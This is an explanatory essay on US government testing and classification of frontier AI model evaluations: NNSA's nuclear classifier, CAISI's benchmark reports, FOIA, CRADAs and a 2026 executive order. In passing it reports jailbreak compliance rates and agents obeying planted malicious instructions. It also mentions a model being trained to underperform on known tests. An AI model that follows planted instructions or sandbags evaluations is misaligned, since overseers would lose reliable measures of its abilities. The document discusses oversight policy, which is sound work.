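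In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. It flagged no harmless queries, so all its errors were dangerous queries that it missed. These made up 5.2% of the dangerous queries and 3.8% of all queries, so about 73% of the queries in the test were dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2).

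FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If it was 300, only about 80 of them were harmless. Getting all 80 right is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter because most people who ask about nuclear topics are harmless. Suppose a company screens 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, its staff would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find nine or ten real cases.

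Anthropic then tried the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well in real use but gave no error rates for real traffic, so the 96% figure describes only artificial prompts.

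The classifier shows that a developer can use a secret finding without learning the secret information behind it. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Its account did not include the test prompts, so an outside physicist can't check whether NNSA's labels were sensible or whether the prompts resembled what people in a real weapons programme would ask.

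### What developers report about government tests

The public may learn little about a government test even when nobody has called it classified. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes CAISI's week of biological red-teaming in two sentences and gives no result. The entry just before it, on two days of testing by an outside biosecurity expert, does include findings. The expert judged some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models, and Anthropic treated this as an early warning sign. The card also reports that red-teaming by "various third parties" showed some increase in risk, though not enough to require extra protections. CAISI may be one of those parties, but a reader can't tell what it contributed.

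Later system cards follow the same pattern. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have reported flaws privately on terms that kept them out of the cards. The cards do show that a developer can publish a government tester's findings without obvious harm.

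### What CAISI has published

The US institute once published such results itself. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

Under its new name, CAISI has published full evaluations mainly of Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It measured ability, cost, security, censorship and popularity.

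When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. In one simulated attack, a DeepSeek model tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

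Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation was clear that "American AI dominates". That seems fair for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40%. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best American model scored 90.2% and V3.1 scored 89%, a lead too small to call dominance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 report on a model from another Chinese company, reprints these scores.

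The second DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, appeared on 1 May 2026, four days before the announcement of the new agreements. It covered nine benchmarks in five fields. These are the scores of three of the models, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Field | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 |
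| PortBench | Programming | No | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | No | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 |

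CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models released only two months earlier.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

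$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap means about fourteen times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

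The table shows which tests account for the eight months. V4 Pro roughly matches or beats Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but is well behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Two of these three tests are private, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the third from a subset of the tasks. A sceptic could say that the verdict depends on tests that outsiders can't repeat. CAISI answers that it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance and that private tests are harder to cheat on. Both positions are reasonable, and readers can weigh them because CAISI disclosed which tests were private and which score was an estimate.

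CAISI published its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a few weeks after Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports of an order to stop publishing such findings. The assessment is more detailed than the announcements of the DeepSeek results, with error ranges for most scores and a description of each benchmark. CAISI also disclosed that it tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without any added filters, since people who download a model and run it themselves would have none. The missing filters may therefore partly explain the Chinese models' weaker protection against misuse. Outside readers could not have known this if the report had given only the final percentages.

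### What outsiders can and cannot check

Outside researchers can check these published evaluations by downloading the Chinese models, running the public benchmarks and comparing their scores with CAISI's. CAISI did a similar check, reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it had set up V4 Pro correctly. Researchers can also check whether scores changed between reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench in the May report and 43.8% in July, with an error range of 5.4 points, so the two reports agree. But nobody else can tell whether PortBench is a good measure of programming without access to the test.

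Almost none of this is possible for the nuclear tests of Claude. Outsiders have no scores, questions or threshold, and no list of the models tested. They can't see whether a later model did worse than an earlier one, or whether the testers had long enough to find out. They have to trust NNSA's competence, which is probably high in nuclear physics but harder to judge in the newer skill of drawing out everything a language model can do. An expert without a clearance could help with that skill, for instance by noticing that the testers had left a filter on.

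The published record is therefore fullest for models that outsiders can test themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can test a Chinese model whose weights are free to download, but only a developer's chosen partners can test an unreleased American one. American models appear in the reports for comparison, sometimes in sensitive fields. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with its filters switched off, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI evidently considered it safe to publish one score for how well an American model turns known flaws into attacks. The Energy Department may have good reasons not to publish even one score for nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot evaluate those reasons.

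## Can the government classify what a developer hands over?

The government usually can't classify what a developer hands over. A document that Anthropic wrote for its own use doesn't become government information just because an agency receives a copy, though other laws can protect it from release. But when the Energy Department tests Claude for nuclear risks, government staff question the model and judge its answers, so the results are government information and an official may classify them. The government can also impose secrecy on wholly private work in two fields, nuclear technology and patents.

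### Four conditions and a list of bans

Executive Order 13526, which still governs classification, lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold. In the text on the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) page, they are:

1. The official has original classification authority, the power to classify something for the first time.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
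3. The information concerns at least one of eight subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The eight subjects are military plans and weapons; information from foreign governments; intelligence and codes; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; the safeguarding of nuclear materials; vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security; and weapons of mass destruction. Almost any serious finding about a frontier model's dangerous abilities would fit one of them, so the subject test rules out little.

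The harm standard further limits what the government can classify. The order defines damage to national security as harm to the national defence or foreign relations of the United States. A developer's loss of customers because a rival has read its test results does not meet that definition. To classify the results, an official would need to explain, for example, how a foreign military could use them.

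The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that doesn't need protection. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

Suppose CAISI's evaluators leave a filter switched on by mistake and report that Heron, the invented model from earlier, is harmless. Nobody may classify the report to hide the mistake, or to spare Heron's developer, Northmoor, bad publicity when a second test goes worse. These bans depend on motive, so an official with a sound security reason may classify a report that also embarrasses the agency. An outsider who can't read the report will struggle to tell which reason mattered. An official who knowingly or negligently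 breaks the rules can face anything from a reprimand to dismissal.

### Who at the Commerce Department can classify

CAISI's parent department, the Department of Commerce, can classify information on its own authority, but only up to Secret. The department's *Information Security and Classification Management* lists three officials with this power: the secretary, the director for security, and a deputy under secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The limit dates to a 2009 presidential order, which also applied it to the secretaries of agriculture and transportation.

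Neither the director of CAISI nor the head of NIST is one of the three. A CAISI analyst who writes something that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to an agency with the right expertise and authority, probably the NSA for a cyber finding or the Energy Department for a nuclear one. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

CAISI's staff can also carry over a classification marking that someone else has already decided on, if they have the required training. Commerce has its own classification guide for this purpose, but it dates from October 2020, three years before CAISI existed, and was almost certainly not written with tests of frontier models in mind. An analyst working on a joint evaluation would find the NSA's or the Energy Department's guidance more useful. CAISI's partners therefore probably make most of the classification decisions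 behind its classified work, even when CAISI writes the report.

### Whose information is it?

In the earlier example, Northmoor's engineers ran experiments three times as fast with Heron as without it. The company measured this speedup for its own purposes and at its own expense. It owns the figure, and the government neither produced nor asked for it. To classify the figure, an official would have to argue that the government "controls" it.

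That argument is weak, though the order leaves some room for it by not defining "control". President Clinton's 1995 order on classification defined the word as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, CAISI doesn't control Northmoor's figure, because no agency originated it and Northmoor can publish it at any time. CAISI does control the copy in its own files, but classifying that copy as Secret would achieve little if Northmoor could still publish the figure.

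The rules for companies that do classified work for the government also limit what can be classified. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, information that such a company originates outside a classified contract is eligible only if it incorporates classified information that the company had already received and if the government at least partly owns, produces or controls the new information. The executive order does not require the first condition. A company that suspects its own work should be classified must protect it provisionally and ask the interested agency for a decision, but in most cases it may keep marking the work as its own property.

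NASA has a rule for private work that it sees as a danger but lacks the power to classify. Its *§ 1203.405* covers proposals that the agency has declined to fund but would want to classify if they were "under Government jurisdiction". NASA does not mark these proposals as classified, but it is to tell the company why safeguarding would be appropriate, unless the explanation is itself too sensitive to give.

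The position changes once government staff use the data in their own analysis. Suppose a CAISI analyst combines Northmoor's figure with intelligence about a Chinese laboratory to estimate how far ahead the American company is. The government produced that estimate, and an official with classification authority could classify it. Northmoor's figure could still appear in the same document in a paragraph marked unclassified.

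The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that no single item does and that meets the usual standards for classification. A table of the same measurement from five developers might qualify because it would show who is ahead and by how much, though each company could still publish its own result.

A contract can also allow the government to classify a company's work. If the NSA hired Northmoor to run secret tests on the company's own computers, Northmoor would be producing the results for the government, and the contract would specify what to classify. It is less clear whether CAISI's voluntary agreements have the same effect. A developer might take a measurement only because CAISI asked for it, and an official could then argue that the company had produced it for the government. Whether that argument would succeed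 may depend on what the agreement says about ownership, and neither CAISI nor the developers have published the terms.

### Nuclear data and patent applications

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to data regardless of who owns it. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the law covers it from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has reviewed it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Energy Department may classify Restricted Data that private parties generate. In 2001, the department classified a laser method of enriching uranium developed by Silex, an Australian company.

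The courts have never fully settled how far this power extends. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author had no clearance and used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution permits such a restraint on private work.

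Language models make the question more practical. If Heron, running on Northmoor's servers, worked out an accurate detail of a weapon's design, the Act's wording would appear to cover the answer, even if nobody at Northmoor knew it was right. That would give a developer a good reason to leave nuclear testing of its models to the Energy Department, as Anthropic does. Restricted Data also has no automatic expiry date, and the Department of Commerce lists it among the records that the public can't ask an agency to review for declassification under the executive order. These rules don't apply to Northmoor's threefold speed-up, which contains no nuclear data.

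The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when somebody files a patent application. If a defence agency, or another agency designated by the president, concludes that publishing the application would harm national security, the commissioner for patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order can cover an invention that the government neither paid for nor owns. In peacetime it lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it year after year. An inventor who knowingly breaks the order risks a fine and up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage the order causes.

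A developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent, and companies often keep their best training methods as trade secrets. The Act also covers inventions rather than measurements. A patent application for a new training algorithm might be placed under a secrecy order, but it wouldn't include a record of how quickly the company's engineers work.

Export controls can also restrict private technology, as Commerce showed with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. These controls limit who may receive or use the technology but do not make it classified.

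### What protects unclassified company information

A developer that shares data with CAISI relies mostly on ordinary commercial law to protect it, starting with FOIA Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in 2019, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media.

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in food stamps. Most courts then let the government withhold such figures only if their release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. A grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court, which abandoned that harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under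 an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three of the nine justices would have still required a showing of genuine harm.

A developer's internal research figures should easily pass this test if the company hasn't published them and CAISI has promised to keep them private. For models in the new federal programme, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) also calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure terms.

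Since 2016, FOIA has separately required an agency to foresee harm from releasing information before withholding it, unless another law prohibits disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosure of much of the information that Exemption 4 covers, so an agency may be able to withhold much of what a developer supplies without having to foresee harm.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's protected information without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, and must lose their job. Disclosure that another law requires is not a crime. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that companies can't sue under the Act, but a company that learns of a planned release in time can ask a court to block it as unlawful.

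Exemption 4 covers only information that the government obtained from somebody else. A score that CAISI's own staff measured when testing a model is the government's information, so Exemption 4 doesn't protect it unless releasing it would reveal something the company supplied.

### Are CAISI's agreements research agreements?

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, can fill that gap. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or other resources for a research project, but the laboratory may not give the partner money. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements* allows federal laboratories such as NIST to sign these agreements with companies.

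Under a CRADA, the laboratory may keep the results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, even if someone requests them under FOIA, provided they would have counted as confidential business information had a company supplied them. The limit is thirty years for certain nuclear information, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*, a plain-language summary of the law. In *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), NIST applies the five-year limit to both project results and secrets that the partner provides. The statute sets a time limit only for the results, but it forbids disclosure of the partner's own confidential information without giving an end date.

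NIST's standard contract, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), suggests what terms a developer would receive. The company marks its proprietary information, and NIST may use it only for the agreed research. NIST must promptly tell the company if anyone requests the information, and may not share it with others without written consent unless FOIA or another law requires it. Before either side publishes data from the project, the other has thirty days to check it for proprietary or patentable material. This review gives the company a chance to remove secrets but not a veto over unflattering results. The contract also preserves employees' rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general.

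CAISI's agreements with developers are probably not CRADAs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. In May 2026 NIST called the ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI simply "agreements". But NIST announced CAISI's deal with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation between organisations, under the headline *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, which suggests that CAISI Identifies its CRADAs as such.

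This evidence isn't conclusive. The statute defines a CRADA by what the parties exchange, not by the document's title, and an arrangement in which a developer provides model access and a federal laboratory provides staff and computers is close to joint research. The developer agreements also allow evaluators from across the government to take part, which NIST's standard contract wouldn't permit without the company's consent. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing the agreements with any sensitive terms removed.

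The Department of Energy's laboratories also use CRADAs. The department's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* directs staff to handle the information under both FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act, and says only that some of it "may qualify" for protection from disclosure. Calling an agreement a CRADA therefore doesn't guarantee that a company's information will be protected.

### One evaluation file, four kinds of protection

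Suppose CAISI and the NSA test whether Heron can hack military networks. The NSA writes fifty tasks based on flaws its own operators use, and the two agencies run the model on government computers. Their file contains the tasks, Heron's raw outputs, its score, and a diagram Northmoor supplied showing how it guards the model's weights.

Somebody then requests the file under FOIA. The request that Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) contains, which concerns the government's unpublished framework for testing models, shows what a requester can ask for. The group, a non-profit organisation, wanted an answer within twenty working days, every part of a record that officials could reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and an index explaining each thing they withheld. For the Heron file, the likely results are these:

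| Part of the file | Protection | Who may see it | For how long | What the requester gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks | Classification | Cleared people with a need to know | Ten years by default, up to 25 | Nothing |
| Raw outputs | Classification for those that reveal a task or a working attack | The same people for those outputs; other staff on the project for the rest | Ten years by default, up to 25, for the classified ones | At most the harmless outputs |
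| Score | Classification if an official can describe the damage; otherwise perhaps a CRADA | Depends on that decision | Up to 25 years if classified; up to five under a CRADA | The score, if neither applies |
| Security diagram | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Officials who need it for the project, and anyone Northmoor chooses | As long as it stays confidential | Nothing |

The test tasks are the easiest material to classify. The NSA produced them, they concern intelligence methods and the weaknesses of computer systems, and publishing them would let adversaries repair the flaws. To withhold them from a FOIA request, the agency would rely on Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. If the test's existence were also classified, the NSA could refuse to confirm or deny having any such file. At Commerce, a classified document found in a FOIA search must go through a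 declassification review before the department completes the request, so someone should at least check whether it still needs to be secret.

An unclassified private test set would be harder to withhold. CAISI has a sensible reason for keeping PortBench, its programming test, private, but FOIA has no exemption for preventing benchmark contamination. Exemption 4 might apply if a contractor had sold CAISI the tasks, but if CAISI's staff wrote them, the office would need a less obvious argument.

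Officials need to sort Heron's outputs one by one. The government generated them on its own computers, so they pass the ownership test even though Northmoor built the model. An output would be classified if it contained a working attack on a military network or repeated enough of a task to reveal it. If Heron only replied that it couldn't do a task, officials might be able to release the reply after removing the question. Northmoor could object that a long run of outputs would help a competitor copy the model. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the company "supplied" text that its model wrote for a government evaluator.

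The score would probably cause the longest argument. If Heron solved 31 of the 50 tasks, that number alone would reveal nothing about the flaws, but an NSA official might argue that a foreign government could use it to identify which model is worth stealing. That argument is harder to make because CAISI published Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score without apparent damage, although ExploitBench uses known flaws and the invented tasks use live ones.

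If no official classifies the score, CAISI has few grounds for withholding it. Exemption 4 fits poorly because the government measured the score itself. Exemption 5 covers drafts and internal advice, so it might protect the evaluators' recommendation to delay Heron's release, but it generally doesn't protect plain facts. If CAISI and Northmoor had signed a CRADA, however, CAISI could probably withhold the score for up to five years. The public's right to see the score could therefore depend on the kind of contract the two sides signed, which is one reason to publish the real agreements.

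The government could also classify the information after receiving a request for it. The executive order allows this if the agency hasn't officially released the information before and the information meets the usual tests for classification. The agency must decide document by document, with its head, its deputy head or its senior classification official taking part or directing the work. These requirements make it more troublesome to classify information after a request than before one.

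Northmoor's security diagram would stay unclassified, since the company drew it for its own use. The government might mark its copy as Controlled Unclassified Information, a label for unclassified material that needs careful handling. The label doesn't create a FOIA exemption, so the agency would still have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold the diagram. Northmoor could show the diagram to an outside security consultant at any time. The diagram's protection could outlast the classification of the tasks, because a trade secret has no fixed expiry date.

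If a government analyst used the diagram to write a memo on how a foreign spy could get past the guards, the memo would be the government's own work, on a subject the order covers. Commerce's director for security could therefore classify it as Secret. Northmoor would still own the diagram, but it could read the memo only through an employee with a clearance, or in an unclassified version that left out whatever the director considered too dangerous to share.

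## What did the June 2026 executive order change?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, changed who tests frontier models but not the rules on classification. It gave the NSA the main authority to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. It also classified the government's benchmarks for that decision and left the Department of Commerce with only an advisory role. Developers could still decline to take part. Within six weeks, the administration had also taken three steps that the order did not call for: it paused CAISI's public reports, forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

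### Mythos and the fight over who tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

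The software's maintainers patched those flaws before Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing it now. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations and more than forty others so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

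Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the NSA was testing Mythos by mid-May. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access to the most capable hacking tools. He thought the Commerce Department should have a role too.

The administration was divided over how large that role should be. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see American safety testing as a weapon.

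Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, took a position between the two. He argued that the intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking and should take part, but shouldn't be solely responsible, because the NSA has no special expertise in judging whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. CAISI also had a head start in building the staff and equipment for testing.

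The dispute may explain why CAISI's May announcement about its new testing agreements disappeared. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that CAISI had to take the page down while the White House worked out its order.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying he worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI. Accounts differ on what role the drafts gave CAISI. The Next Web described a formal mandate for the office and reporting requirements for developers. The draft that Politico obtained gave a task to the commerce secretary but did not mention NIST, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier version reportedly had a 90-day review period. The order that Trump signed on 2 June set a 30-day limit and included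 neither a mandate for CAISI nor a reporting requirement.

Anthropic took part in the discussions that led to the order. At the end of June, the company said it had spent ten weeks working with the National Cyber Director's office, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies while the government developed its approach.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Much of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system:

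- the Treasury;
- the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, acting through the NSA;
- the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The order required consultation with the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary. The commerce secretary was to act through the director of NIST, so CAISI, which is part of NIST, could contribute, but the order doesn't name it.

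Clause (a) required the departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts toward that threshold, so Heron, the invented model from earlier, would not be covered if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

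Biden's reporting requirement used a public threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so a developer could work out in advance whether a model would cross it. A threshold based on a model's capabilities is probably a better guide to danger than one based on the size of its training run. But if the benchmarks are secret, a developer can't apply it without the government's help.

The clause continues that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Washington Technology took this to mean that the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. Read literally, it could also mean that the NSA director sets the threshold. Senator Budd's office read it as giving the director power over when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Washington Technology's reading makes the most practical sense, since somebody has to judge each model. Under any reading, the director must consult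 the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Commerce is not on that list, although it helps design the process.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

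The government gets access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Axios described the period as ending with public release, which could be much later. Suppose Heron's developer, Northmoor, gives the NSA access on 1 March, a group of banks access on 31 March, and the public access in June. The 30 days end when the banks get access. The order sets no minimum, so three days of access would also satisfy it. It also doesn't specify what happens if a company releases a model to the public without first releasing it to trusted partners.

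Government access comes with "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These terms would protect Northmoor from an official who copied the model's weights or passed its secrets to a competitor. "Use" presumably means the two sides can limit what the government does with the model, for instance by allowing tests but not live hacking operations. The order leaves the wording to the framework.

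Collecting so much information in one place is risky even under good terms. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could become a target for attackers. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. If so, the framework could give the government more technical information than hacking scores alone.

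Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Northmoor can therefore refuse to take part and still release Heron, as far as this order is concerned. But the clause limits only section 3. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### What the order made secret

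The order uses the word "classified" once in section 3, to describe the benchmarking process, and doesn't apply it to the framework. This distinction matters because the framework is a set of terms between the government and private companies, most of which the public could read without learning how the NSA tests a model.

| Part of section 3 | Secrecy under the order |
|---|---|
| Benchmarking process | Classified |
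| Threshold for a covered model | Not specified, but probably classified because it comes from that process |
| Assessments of models | Agencies share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Voluntary framework | None specified |
| A developer's model in government hands | Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms |

There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because publishing the tasks would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and let a developer train a model to do badly on them. The case for keeping the threshold secret is harder to judge. A rule such as "any model that can take over a fully patched phone without help" would reveal little about the NSA's methods, and developers could plan around it. But if the government published a threshold of 31 out of 50 secret tasks, it would mean nothing to an outsider.

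The provision on sharing assessments allows unclassified summaries, but the words "as appropriate" do not require them. The order lists developers and researchers as recipients and does not mention Congress or the public.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a separate directive on how defence and intelligence agencies should use AI. It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, so the earlier division of testing work no longer has formal force.

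Biden's document assigned agencies to test frontier models for dangers to the country, with the AI Safety Institute leading the unclassified work. Trump's is mainly meant to get the best commercial models from several suppliers into military and intelligence use quickly, and to make sure they work. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or materially alter a system the armed forces depend on.

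Trump's memorandum, unlike Biden's, was not addressed to the secretary of commerce. It gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national-security work "at appropriate classification levels". The White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director were to review the methods before any publication. The memorandum also called for a test range for national-security uses of AI, and for partnerships in which the NSA and other agencies would run red-team exercises with willing companies, help vet their staff and share intelligence about threats.

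The new memorandum omits several duties from 2024, including the thirty-day deadline for sharing test results with the institute and the annual reports to the president. It also assigns nobody to test whether frontier models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber. Some of this may be in a classified annex, which was due within 90 days.

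The work may have continued. CAISI still has its instructions from the commerce secretary and its agreements with developers, and it was involved in a public chemistry benchmark in October. But its director can no longer cite the 2024 memorandum and its thirty-day deadline when asking to see another agency's classified results.

### CAISI's reports stop

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new order. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

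The instruction came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to hold back some findings, since an attacker who read how testers got past a model's safeguards could use the same methods. The NSA had not yet decided which cyber results its new process would treat as secret.

It is a weaker reason to pause everything, because CAISI's published evaluations had mostly covered Chinese models that anyone could download, and they gave scores rather than instructions. Later in June, Senator Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible. CAISI published its long assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so either the pause had exceptions or officials were applying it mainly to American models.

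The timing also weakens the argument that the pause was temporary. The framework was finished by early August, but ABC News still reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded to the Journal's report by calling the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", but did not explain the pause or say how long it would last. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

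### Two models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day of the Journal's report. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive forbidding access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

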